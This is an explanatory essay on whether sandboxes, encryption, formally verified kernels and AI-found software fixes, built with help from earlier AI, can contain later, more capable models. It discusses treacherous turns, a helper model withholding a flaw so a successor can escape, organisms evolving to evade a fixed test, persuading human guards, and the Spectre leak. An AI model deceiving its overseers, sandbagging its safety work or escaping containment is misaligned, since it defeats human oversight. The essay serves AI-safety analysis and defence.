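# Can protections built with early superintelligent help keep up with more capable AI systems?

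## What is racing against what

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Such a system could do enormous harm if it pursued aims its makers never wanted, and nobody yet knows a reliable way to keep one under control. One hope is that the first very capable systems could do much of the work of building protections, and do it well enough that people can keep control of later, more capable ones. No one has yet used a superintelligent system this way, so the evidence on whether it would work is indirect and comes from weaker models, computer security and argument.

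Here, the *controlled system* is the AI system, or its successor, that the protections must restrain. The *helper* is the early, very capable AI system that helps build the protections. *Hardening* means strengthening protections before a more capable system tests them.

One example is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep the program running inside it away from every other machine and file. Suppose a developer has a model, A, and plans to train a stronger one, B. The developer wants to keep B in the sandbox at least until it knows how B behaves, so the developer first has A try to break out and fixes any weaknesses A finds.

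### The hopeful argument

The argument runs in four steps.

1. The developer has a helper that is very capable, but not so capable that existing precautions fail against it. Model A attacks the sandbox, reports the ways out and helps to close them.
2. The stronger sandbox makes B safer to use than it would otherwise have been. The developer can study B at some leisure and give it real work.
3. Part of that work is protection. B finds flaws that A missed, so the sandbox that B prepares for the next model, C, is better than the one A prepared for B.
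4. The developer repeats the steps with C and with the models after it.

This approach is attractive because people never have to design protections on their own against something far smarter than they are. They have to get the start right, and each step after that is small.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* assumes that control becomes infeasible once AI systems are capable enough, so control matters less as time goes on. At some point, people would have to hand AI systems nearly all the work of building their successors and aligning them (giving them the aims that people intend). The essay favours doing this with systems no smarter than top human experts, partly because people can check weaker systems more easily. Such systems might still run more than 30 times as fast as a person. If they start out sufficiently well aligned and wise, they will make their successors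 more so, and the first generation's faults will shrink in later generations instead of growing.

The essay calls this self-correcting region a "Basin of Good Deference". It states with fair confidence that something like it exists, but says it is unclear how the basin works and how hard it is to enter. Given a good start, the essay puts the chance of success above 90% (with a question mark), even if the developer is only about a month ahead of outside dangers. That estimate depends mostly on the assumption of a good start. The essay mostly leaves to separate work the possibility that the first helpers are secretly working against the people who rely on them.

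### Where the idea comes from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak, because open resistance would fail, and misbehaves once people can no longer stop it. He saw confinement as a temporary aid, useful while people worked out how to give the system good aims. A reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 13*, adds that confinement only stalls a superintelligence, and that someone less careful may build an unconfined one in the meantime. But the guide also raises the possibility that a confined AI might help people reach a more stable situation, which is the idea behind the hopeful argument.

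Bostrom's book describes a way for less capable minds to check more capable ones. Developers would enhance a few members of a group of digital minds, have the unenhanced members examine the result, and extend the enhancement only if the examiners find no corruption. The weak point, as Bostrom acknowledges, is that people can validate the tests only on minds within the existing range of ability, and must then apply them to minds outside it.

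OpenAI turned a related idea into a company plan in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). It argued that current alignment methods depend on people judging an AI system's work, and that people will not be able to judge systems much smarter than themselves. So a new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and use vast amounts of computing power to make up for its limited ability, so that it could help align superintelligence step by step. To check this researcher, the team would use AI to help evaluate AI, search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internals, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether the team's methods caught them. OpenAI gave the project four years and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured up to July 2023.

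The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen unnamed sources who agreed that the team never got close to the pledged share and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had ever settled how to count the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". By August, several more safety researchers had left, including cofounder John Schulman (Fortune, 2024).

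The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but nobody carried out the plan, so the episode is otherwise poor evidence about whether the plan was technically sound. It is better evidence about the company's priorities, because protective work needed the same chips as the company's other work and, if Kahn's sources are right, usually did not get them.

### The objection

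A helper can test a protection only against the attacks it can think of, and a more capable system may think of others. The *design level* of a protection is the capability of the systems that built and tested it, and the *attack level* is the capability of the system it later faces. When A finishes with the sandbox, the design level is A's. When the developer loads B, the attack level is B's, and it rises again with C. The design level stays the same until someone hardens the sandbox again.

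A little notation shows where the hopeful argument is exposed. Let $c_n$ be the capability of the $n$-th model, and $f_n$ the attack level at which the protection built with that model's help fails. For the steps to repeat safely, the developer needs

$$f_n > c_{n+1} \quad \text{for every } n.$$

But a thorough test by model $n$ shows only that $f_n > c_n$, and even that assumes the model tried its best and reported everything it found. If A has some reason to want later models free, it can leave one flaw unreported.

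The *margin* is how far the attack level can rise before the protection fails, so at the time of the test it is $f_n - c_n$. Say that A has a capability of 100 on some scale, and that the easiest remaining escape takes a capability of 130. The margin is 30. B, at 120, stays in. C, at 140, gets out, unless the developer has used B to harden the sandbox in the meantime. The awkward part is that the developer knows the 100 and does not know the 130. (A single scale also flatters the developer's position. B could be slightly better than A overall and much better at the one skill that escape requires.)

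Watching B inside the sandbox does not solve this problem. Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, quotes Bostrom's reason, which is that systems with good and bad aims will both behave well in the sandbox because good behaviour gets them released. Muehlhauser also describes a case from simulated evolution, in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from replicating faster. He measured each new mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates eventually rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment by its unchanging inputs and to stop replicating while they were in it. Ofria then made the test inputs match the random ones outside. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so a share of them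 slipped through each test.

These organisms did not plan, yet selection was enough to defeat a fixed test twice. This should worry anyone who relies on a sandbox trial. Ofria eventually succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. This worked because he could inspect everything about organisms far simpler than himself. The developer in the example loses that advantage as B improves.

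One response is to accept that every safety margin is limited and keep renewing it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach, which roughly follows this strategy. The plan is to prepare for capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several scales of inputs such as computing power, and to defer the rest rather than try to protect against arbitrarily capable systems now. The paper assumes that general capability will not make large sudden jumps while these inputs grow gradually, but it does not assume that progress will be gradual in calendar time. If AI comes to automate research, progress could become so fast that people have very little time to react, and AI systems may have to take on more of the safety work themselves.

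How long the margin lasts therefore depends on how fast the attack level rises. If the margin is 30 and the attack level rises by 5 a month, the developer has six months to finish the next round of hardening; at 15 a month, it has two. Real growth rates are harder to quantify. The *window for hardening* is the time between AI becoming able to build strong protections and AI becoming able to defeat the protections in place. For the sandbox, the window opens when A can strengthen it substantially and closes when some system can escape from the sandbox as it then stands. A repair written by A doesn't help keep the window open until it is installed. There might be no window, since a system able to find a subtle flaw may be equally able to exploit it.

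### Whose capability is rising

The attack level can rise because A itself improves. Further training would raise it, and better tools or more time on a problem might too. This case is easy to overlook because no new model arrives to prompt a new test. A has also spent weeks attacking this sandbox and may have learned more about it than the developer's engineers have.

The developer has its strongest advantages against B, a successor that it trains. It decides when training starts, so it can first put the sandbox through another round of testing, and it can postpone B if A is still finding serious flaws. It can also keep A as a guard. B starts without A's experience of the sandbox, as long as the developer keeps reports of A's work out of B's training data.

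A rival's system, by contrast, was never in the sandbox. It attacks from outside, against company networks, power grids or the stored weights of B (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief can copy and run). The developer can't choose when the attack comes or how capable the attacking system is. But it may have *lead time*, the period it can use to work on protection before a rival overtakes it. That time goes to the *safety tax*, the extra effort needed to make a system of a given capability safe, relative to the effort of building it. Redwood Research considers a closely related tax, the effort of keeping AI systems fit for people to defer to, and thinks it could be negligible or as much as ten times the effort spent on capability. If the tax is high, the essay says, good helpers can gain time, for instance by negotiating with rivals or giving them better alignment methods.

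The cases also interact. The same essay allows that a developer under outside threat might sometimes lower the overall risk by making its own systems more capable than the level at which it can be confident they are aligned. In the example, a developer that feared a rival would put B in the sandbox before the sandbox was ready.

### What a protection rests on

A real sandbox has many parts, and they do not all weaken in the same way as B improves.

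Some parts rest on mathematical or physical limits. If the machine has no network hardware, B cannot send a message over a network. If the developer has encrypted a disk with a sound cipher and keeps the key elsewhere, B would have to try more keys than any computer could. Being more intelligent would not let B change these limits, but B may get around them by persuading a technician to carry a drive out or by noticing that someone left the key in memory.

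The security of the sandbox's software depends instead on people and helpers having found and fixed its flaws, as Mozilla has been doing with AI help in Firefox. Each repair removes one way out, and the sandbox holds as long as the remaining ones are too hard for B to find. Any increase in attack ability therefore directly reduces the safety margin. But a program of fixed size has a finite number of flaws, so enough rounds of hardening might remove nearly all of them, at least if programmers stop adding new code.

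The developer may also use A as a guard that reads every command B issues and raises the alarm at anything suspicious. Unlike a wall, this protection relies on a weaker system understanding what B is doing. Shah and colleagues assume that supervision gets harder as the capability gap widens, especially at machine scale and speed. They also expect monitoring to benefit from rising AI capability, since a developer can upgrade the guard. The margin here therefore depends more on the capability gap between A and B than on B's absolute capability.

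The developer decides how these parts combine. If B can escape by defeating any one of them, the sandbox's margin is that of its weakest part. For example, an unbreakable cipher doesn't help if B can trick a guard into approving the transfer. The margin is at least that of the strongest part if B has to defeat them all.

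## Protections that rest on mathematical or physical limits

The cipher on the sandbox's disk is the easiest protection to quantify. A cipher scrambles data with a key, which is a string of bits. If the cipher is sound, an attacker can do no better than try keys until one works. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and therefore the computing power the attacker needs, but adds almost no work for the developer.

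### How long a key lasts

Assume that an attacker can try $2^{80}$ keys in a year and that its computing power grows fivefold every year. After $t$ years it can try

$$2^{80} \times 5^t \approx 2^{80 + 2.32t}$$

keys a year, a gain of about 2.3 bits each year. A 128-bit key then lasts (128 − 80)/2.32 years, or about 21, and a 256-bit key lasts about 76.

The starting figure is an assumption, but an error in it would change the results only modestly. In 2025 the specialised chips of the Bitcoin network computed about $2^{95}$ hashes a year, and a hash is a scrambling operation roughly comparable to trying one key. An attacker who started at that rate would cut both lifetimes by six or seven years. The 76-year estimate is probably too low anyway, because physical limits would stop the growth first. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so an ordinary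 computer would need the sun's entire energy output for more than $10^{22}$ years just to count to $2^{256}$.

The attacker's capability level affects this calculation only through computing power. A more intelligent attacker with the same chips tries the same number of keys, so its intelligence doesn't help unless it finds a better method than trying keys.

### When someone finds a better method

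The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key, in 1977. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day, and they expected falling prices to make such attacks much more widely affordable in about ten years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. This was the kind of attack Diffie and Hellman had predicted, though it came later than they expected. By then cryptographers had found shortcuts, and the best one cut the work from $2^{56}$ steps to about $2^{43}$. But it needed trillions of messages in both plain and encrypted form, so trying every key remained more practical.

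An early estimate of how long it would take to break RSA was too high by a factor of more than $10^{15}$. RSA is a cipher whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring, which means finding the two large primes that someone has multiplied together. Its inventors published a message protected by a 129-digit number, RSA-129, and offered $100 to anyone who could read it. One of them, Ron Rivest, estimated that factoring the number would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers factored it 17 years later, in April 1994, after eight months of computing. They used a method that nobody had invented when Rivest made his estimate. Faster computers also helped, but they could not have closed the gap on their own.

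Factoring has much more mathematical structure to exploit than a well-designed cipher like DES. But nobody has proved that any cipher in everyday use is hard to break. People trust these ciphers because good cryptographers have tried to break them and failed, which shows only that the ciphers have withstood attackers of about that skill.

Quantum computers offer another kind of better method for breaking ciphers. Grover's algorithm (1996) searches $N$ keys in about $\sqrt{N}$ steps, which reduces a 128-bit key to 64 bits' worth of work and a 256-bit key to 128. By the calculation above, the shorter key would already be broken and the longer one would last 21 years. That is too pessimistic, because quantum steps are slow and splitting the search among a thousand machines makes it only about 32 times faster. Even without these limits, doubling the key length would restore the margin. Shor's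 algorithm (1994) is a far greater threat to RSA, because it factors numbers so efficiently that longer keys hardly help. The remedy is to switch to ciphers that rest on other mathematical problems. No quantum computer can yet run Shor's algorithm on numbers of practical size, but estimates of the machine required have shrunk. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a standard RSA key would take 20 million quantum bits. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under one million by using better algorithms and error correction.

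A one-time pad has no such weakness. It combines a message with a random key of the same length that is never reused. Every possible message is then equally consistent with what the attacker sees, so greater intelligence doesn't help the attacker work out the real one. The pad is awkward to use because someone has to deliver all that key material in secret. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe a series of defences against an imagined AI eavesdropper. As the eavesdropper progresses from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, the defenders take their keys offline, shield their equipment, adopt ciphers that resist quantum attack and finally turn to the pad. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that each layer slows the attacker and raises the chance of catching it, though they don't claim that the layers make anyone invulnerable.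 They say the hypothesis still needs testing.

Encryption mostly protects data that is not in use. To run B, the developer normally has to decrypt its weights, and from then on the sandbox's software controls what B can access.

### Proving that a kernel does what it should

Testing cannot show that this software is free of flaws. *seL4*, an account of one of the best-known verification projects, gives an example. A program divides x by y if x is smaller than y, and otherwise divides y by x. Two tests (4 and 2, then 8 and 16) run every line, but the program crashes if x is −1 and y is 0. Formal verification replaces the tests with a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets a written specification for every possible input.

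The seL4 team did this for a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what memory every other program can access. Any bug there can do unlimited damage. The team kept its kernel to 8,700 lines of C code and 600 of assembly by moving everything it could out into ordinary programs. The proof took four steps.

1. The team wrote an abstract specification, which states what each kernel operation does but not how. It says, for instance, that the kernel may run any program that is ready to run.
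2. They wrote a working prototype in Haskell, a language that suits mathematical reasoning, and imported it into a theorem prover as a second, more detailed specification. This one fixes the order in which waiting programs take their turns.
3. They rewrote the prototype by hand in C to make it fast, and gave the prover a precise model of what each C statement does to the machine's memory.
4. They proved that the C code does only what the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification allows only what the abstract one does.

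The fourth step works by matching states. Whenever the C code can move from one state to another, the proof has to show that the specification has a corresponding move that leaves the two in matching states again. If this holds for every move, it holds for runs of any length.

The team assumed that programs running on the kernel could do anything with the memory they are allowed to change. The proof therefore covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones, however clever they are. In the notation used earlier, $f_n$ is infinite if the model is right. The proof also shows that the verified code is free of whole classes of flaw, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, whereas structural defences like those in Firefox limit what an attacker gains from a flaw.

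Designing and writing the kernel took about two and a half person-years, and the proof took about 20, including 9 on tools and libraries that others could reuse. The team thought a similar kernel would need only 6. The last stage of the proof uncovered 160 bugs in the C code, of which testing and other checks had found just 16. Changing the kernel also takes a lot of work. One optimisation involved less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and proving it correct took about another person-year. A developer who rebuilds the sandbox for each new model would have to keep repeating this kind of work.

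The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found verified code departing from its specification. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of code and hardware behaviour that the proof assumed to be correct. This is the project's own count, and the kernel faced no attacker far beyond human ability in those years. Still, the contrast is hard to explain unless the proof helped keep defects out of the verified code.

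### What the model leaves out

The first seL4 proof assumed that the compiler (which turns C into machine code), the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware work correctly. An automatic tool has since removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists possible faults in start-up code, hand-written assembly and the handling of caches, the small fast memories inside a processor.

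*seL4 from general purpose to proof information flow enforcement* later proved that a suitably configured kernel stops programs from passing information to each other without permission. Even this proof leaves out covert channels, which carry information through something not designed for communication. The most important of these is timing. A program that learns how long an operation took may learn something about the data involved.

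Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, turned this into a practical attack on most modern processors. When a processor has to check whether an address is in the permitted range, it often predicts the result from earlier checks and continues before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the work it did in the meantime. An attacker first supplies permitted addresses, so that the processor predicts the check will pass, and then supplies a forbidden one. The processor briefly reads the secret stored there and uses it to choose which other piece of memory to load. It then discards this work, but the loaded piece stays in the cache. The attacker times its own reads, and the fast one shows which piece was loaded and therefore what the secret is.

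Spectre can leak a program's secrets even when the proof that the program meets its specification still holds, because the official description of a processor's instructions does not cover timing. *Time Protection* (2018) judged that the formal methods of the day could not prove that a realistic system had no timing channels at all. On some processors, the kernel also had no way to clear all of the internal state, which left channels that no software could close. Researchers have since been working to extend the seL4 proofs to cover timing.

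The attacker's capability matters again when hardware can leak secrets. Processors had been executing instructions speculatively since the mid-1990s, but it took researchers more than twenty years to publish how this could leak data. A system that understood hardware much better than people do might find another such leak in far less time.

### Safety cases built on proofs

Some researchers want to extend proofs from kernels to AI systems and the machinery around them. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only way to control AI at or above human level, because even the most intelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. They would have AI write "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Special hardware would check the proof and block any code without a valid one. They would protect nuclear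 weapons and biological laboratories this way first, then the chips that run AI and the factories that make them.

Proofs support the hopeful argument because checking one takes very little ability, even though finding it can take a great deal. The seL4 team estimated that someone could write an independent proof checker in a few hundred lines of code. The developer could therefore accept a proof from model A without trusting A. If A wanted to leave a way out for B, it could not just leave a flaw that the specification forbids unreported, because the proof would fail. It would have to find a gap in the specification, the model of the system or the checker.

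Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the systems carrying proofs will mostly not be neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify. Instead, one AI would learn how to do a task, and another would rewrite what it had learned as ordinary code. Nobody knows how to do this for a general-purpose language model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of AI writing verified software but thinks that anyone who built such software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. If so, the safety tax would be too high for a developer with rivals.

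Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a broader scheme with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system stays within them. The promise can be a bound on probability. If $W$ is the set of world models that the developer considers possible, a simple version is

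$$P_w(\text{the system violates the specification}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } w \in W.$$

If the real world resembles nothing in $W$, the inequality can be true and useless.

Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody can turn physics, biology and society into symbols accurately enough. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander but proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails. He thinks that proving a DNA synthesiser cannot make anything harmful would require a model that predicts how a new virus affects a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell.

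*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 proposal, argues that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees is imprecise, but engineers can rely on it if it is right. Similarly, a developer could guarantee that a virus won't infect people by checking that none of its proteins can get it through the membrane of a human cell. This requires modelling only a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, not whole human bodies. The test would err on the side of caution and also reject some useful gene therapies. The paper adds that monitors could watch for departures from the model and switch to a simpler, safer controller. Martinez Suñe makes the related point that the proposal asks only for a bound on the chance of harm, not the promise of zero failures that Dickson criticises.

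I.e., the two sides partly disagree about what counts as a guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory brought the rate below 0.4%. Dickson would call that an estimate, though a welcome one. But a capable AI system might search for conditions that a protection's designers forgot to model, which makes soundness much harder to achieve against such an adversary than against the weather. The virus example has the same weakness, since a proof that something cannot enter cells does not show that it is harmless.

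According to the reply, the approach suits well-understood domains such as electrical grids and software, but not chatbots or anything else that depends on what individual people do. It also targets a range of AI capability whose upper end is a system able to discover and exploit new physical principles purely by computation. Few proposals specify the level of attack at which they would be expected to fail. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had already raised the same worry that a safety proof may lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories.

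### How cheap proofs are getting

Dickson accepts that AI will probably help with proofs, but he doubts that it will help soon enough with models and specifications, which he thinks are harder. The evidence so far fits that division fairly well.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) asked language models to write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, and on 27% in Lean, where they had to write more of the proof themselves. The paper also reports a rise from 68% to 96% in just over a year on an older test, in which models fill in missing proof hints in Dafny programs. This rise slightly overstates the progress. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96% counts every program that at least one model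 solved, and that the best single model reached about 89%.

These results come from 2025 models, and newer ones probably do better. A bigger limitation is that most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. In seL4, 80% of the effort in the first main proof went into invariants, facts that must stay true throughout the kernel whatever it does, and a short exercise has few of them. Still, according to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), the main bottleneck has long been writing the hints and intermediate facts that a prover needs, and AI is getting better at this work. If a helper could cut 20 person-years to a few days, the developer would have time to verify the sandbox again after each change.

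The developer would still have to read the specification. Dafny lets a programmer declare a statement true without proving it, or turn verification off for part of a program, so a careless check might accept an incomplete proof. A simple scan can catch both. It is much harder to notice that a specification of several thousand lines permits something nobody wanted.

### The containment theorem

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people. This seems to rule out protections that keep up with more capable AI systems. The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

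Suppose a procedure, Harm, could always correctly determine whether a program causes harm. For any program $T$ and input $I$, one can write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when $T$ stops on $I$, so applying Harm to it would determine whether $T$ stops. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program and input, so Harm cannot exist.

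The theorem rules out only a procedure that judges every program and is never wrong, and a developer does not need one. The sandbox could refuse any program that arrives without a valid proof of safety. This would turn away many harmless programs, but the theorem allows it, and checking a proof is a routine computation. People can also often settle particular cases of a question that has no general solution. The seL4 team, for example, proved that every call to its kernel finishes, although Turing showed that no procedure can decide whether any given program finishes.

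Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted kinds of program, but argue that a superintelligence could not be one of them, because it must be able to run any computation and respond to the state of the whole world. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will prove what B will do, but a weaker reason to doubt proofs about the sandbox. The seL4 proof shows only that the kernel handles a program's requests correctly, whatever the program computes. A developer does not have to predict what B will compute to prove that B cannot write to a certain part of memory.

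The kernel cannot judge the output that the developer wants from B. If B writes advice and people follow it, the harm depends on what the advice leads them to do. That harm would be hard to specify even if Turing's problem had a solution.

### After a perfect proof

Even if A delivers a flawless proof of the whole sandbox, the developer still has to know that the actual machine matches the one in the proof. Dickson points out that a chip may contain manufacturing faults or a hidden back door, and that inspecting every transistor may be impossible. As the reply to him suggests, cryptographic signatures can show that nobody has swapped the software, but they depend on hardware that somebody still has to trust. Even hardware with no back door can behave in ways its makers did not expect. In 2014 researchers described Rowhammer, in which a program reads the same rows of memory so rapidly that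 bits flip in neighbouring rows it has no permission to change.

The specification may also forbid the wrong thing. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a computer that lets in a thief with a stolen password still meets that specification.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat the people who hold the passwords as another side channel, and suggest requiring several people to approve anything important, or splitting a secret so that no one person holds it all. They doubt that an AI could count on persuading people, and think that each attempt would risk exposing the AI. Some informal evidence suggests otherwise. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* mentions the AI-box experiment, in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined superintelligence and often talked the person guarding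 him into letting him out. He ran only a handful of these games and kept the transcripts private, so they show little more than that some people give in to a human persuader.

Proof-based proposals offer little protection against an AI that persuades people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would construct a sound model of human psychology, and it is hard to see where one would start. Requiring several people's approval helps, but it helps less as the attacker becomes more persuasive. If opening the sandbox takes three people's consent, and B has an independent 20% chance of persuading each of them, B persuades all three less than 1% of the time. A more persuasive C, with an 80% chance for each person, succeeds about half the time, and more often if the same argument works on all of them.

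## Hardening software by finding and fixing flaws

Even if B can't persuade anyone to let it out, it can look for a way out through the software. Only a small part of a real sandbox is likely to be proven secure, because operating systems and the programs on them run to millions of lines of code. For the rest, the developer has to find the flaws before B does. So it matters whether the next model can find flaws that the previous one missed.

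Some of the best public evidence comes from Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, which several generations of AI models searched for flaws during 2026. Firefox is a reasonable stand-in for the developer's sandbox because web pages contain programs written by strangers, and Firefox runs these programs in restricted processes, separate from the privileged parent process that controls the browser.

### The Firefox scans

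In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent two weeks searching Firefox for flaws with Claude Opus 4.6 and sent Mozilla 112 reports. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs as a result, and 22 of them were security flaws. Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 high severity. Anthropic says this is almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

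Mozilla then built its own system to search for bugs, described in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. In earlier experiments, models such as GPT-4 had only read the code, and they raised too many false alarms to be useful. The new system is a harness, a program that gives a model tools and instructions and runs it many times. It assigns the model a file, tells it there is a bug in this part of the code, and asks for a test case that triggers the bug. The model can run its test case, so the harness can discard reports whose test case doesn't trigger a bug. Engineers then remove duplicates, judge how serious each bug is, and write and test the fixes.

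When the harness looks for sandbox escapes, it lets the model rewrite any code that runs inside the restricted process. This setup assumes that an attacker has already taken over that process through another flaw, and tests whether they can get from there into the parent process.

Mozilla first used Opus 4.6 to look for security bugs in Firefox, then switched to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had withheld from public release. Mythos found 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning ordinary browsing could trigger them. It rated 80 moderate, because the victim would have to do something unusual, and 11 low.

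Some of the bugs that models found in this period were 15 or 20 years old. One involved a table cell set to span all the remaining rows. Firefox limits how many rows a cell can span, but the limit didn't apply to this kind of cell, so a table with more than 65,535 rows overflowed the 16-bit field that stored the number. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs, had missed the bug for years.

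Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The Mythos model found 271 of them, outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found another 111 itself. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos, bringing its total to roughly 310. Other models in the same harness found about another third, and older techniques such as fuzzing found the rest.

In November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, which it describes as a model trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). OpenAI credited it with finding 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. Brian Grinstead, a Firefox engineer, said the model found new high-severity flaws even after Mozilla had used several generations of models to harden Firefox further (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*,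 2026).

Mozilla's published records only partly confirm the figure of 81. *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) credits several high-severity flaws to Amy Burnett, an OpenAI researcher, but doesn't say which model she used, if any. A Turkish news report, Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*, counts nine flaws credited to her in that release and 41 reported by OpenAI in Firefox 159, which came out two weeks later. Together that makes 50. Some of the other 31 may still have been waiting for a fix, since Mozilla had released fixes for many of the 81 but apparently not all. Some of the 50 may have been found by other OpenAI models.

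### Comparing the scans

The searches differed in too many ways for the figures 22, 271 and 81 to measure how many flaws each model left for the next one.

Anthropic found the 22 flaws in two weeks of work. Mozilla found many more when it ran the same model in its own harness, so part of the jump to 271 came from better tools. The 271 also include moderate and low-severity bugs, so OpenAI's 81 is more fairly compared with the 180 that Mozilla rated high-severity.

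The models did not search the same code either. Mozilla pointed its harness at particular files and functions, chosen partly by human judgement and partly from automated signals. A flaw in a file that Mythos never examined is not evidence about Mythos's ability. OpenAI may have concentrated on different parts of the browser. According to Tamindir, none of the 41 flaws it found in Firefox 159 was a sandbox escape, while Mozilla's own team found 12 escapes that it fixed in the same release. Programmers also kept changing Firefox between April and November, so some of the 81 flaws may not have existed when Mythos searched.

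Other models had also searched Firefox in the meantime. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported in June that the company's models were already finding and patching critical flaws in major browsers. GPT-6 Cyber therefore found the 81 after all of this work, and it might have found many more in the April version of Firefox.

Public bug counts are also an unreliable measure of security, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. Mozilla used to group many of the memory bugs it found internally under one identifier, but now publishes a separate advisory for each.

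These figures are not enough to calculate what share of flaws each model missed. They do show that the next model still found serious flaws in Firefox after years of fuzzing and several rounds of AI scanning. The ages of the 81 flaws would help show how many Mythos missed, since it missed any that were already there in April in files it had searched.

OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel offers a cleaner comparison, although it measures a different skill. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 kernel vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack) for 948 of them, compared with 166 for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same testing system. Later models may therefore be able to exploit flaws that earlier ones could not. GPT-6 Cyber also showed that 30 known Firefox issues were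 more severe than previously reported.

Mozilla already allows for this to some extent. It generally rates bugs without first trying to build an exploit, and treats any bug with certain kinds of memory error as potentially exploitable. This means it fixes some bugs urgently when it didn't need to, but a developer preparing for a stronger attacker would want the same rule.

### Searches that found little

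Some evidence points the other way. In JavaScript, many objects inherit their behaviour from shared objects called prototypes. An attacker who can alter a prototype in Firefox's parent process also changes every object that inherits from it, and may be able to use this to escape the sandbox. Security researchers had reported several such escapes in recent years. Mozilla froze the prototypes by default, so that nothing could alter them, instead of fixing the escapes one at a time. Its engineers later read the logs of the AI searches and saw many attempts at this kind of escape, which the frozen prototypes had blocked.

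This repair removes a step that a whole family of attacks needs, so it does not depend on anyone having found every flaw of that kind. That makes it more likely to hold against the next model. But structural defences are also code and can have flaws, and the models still found other ways to escape. One got out of RLBox, a separate sandbox that Firefox uses for code from outside libraries, through a gap in the logic that checks values as they cross the boundary.

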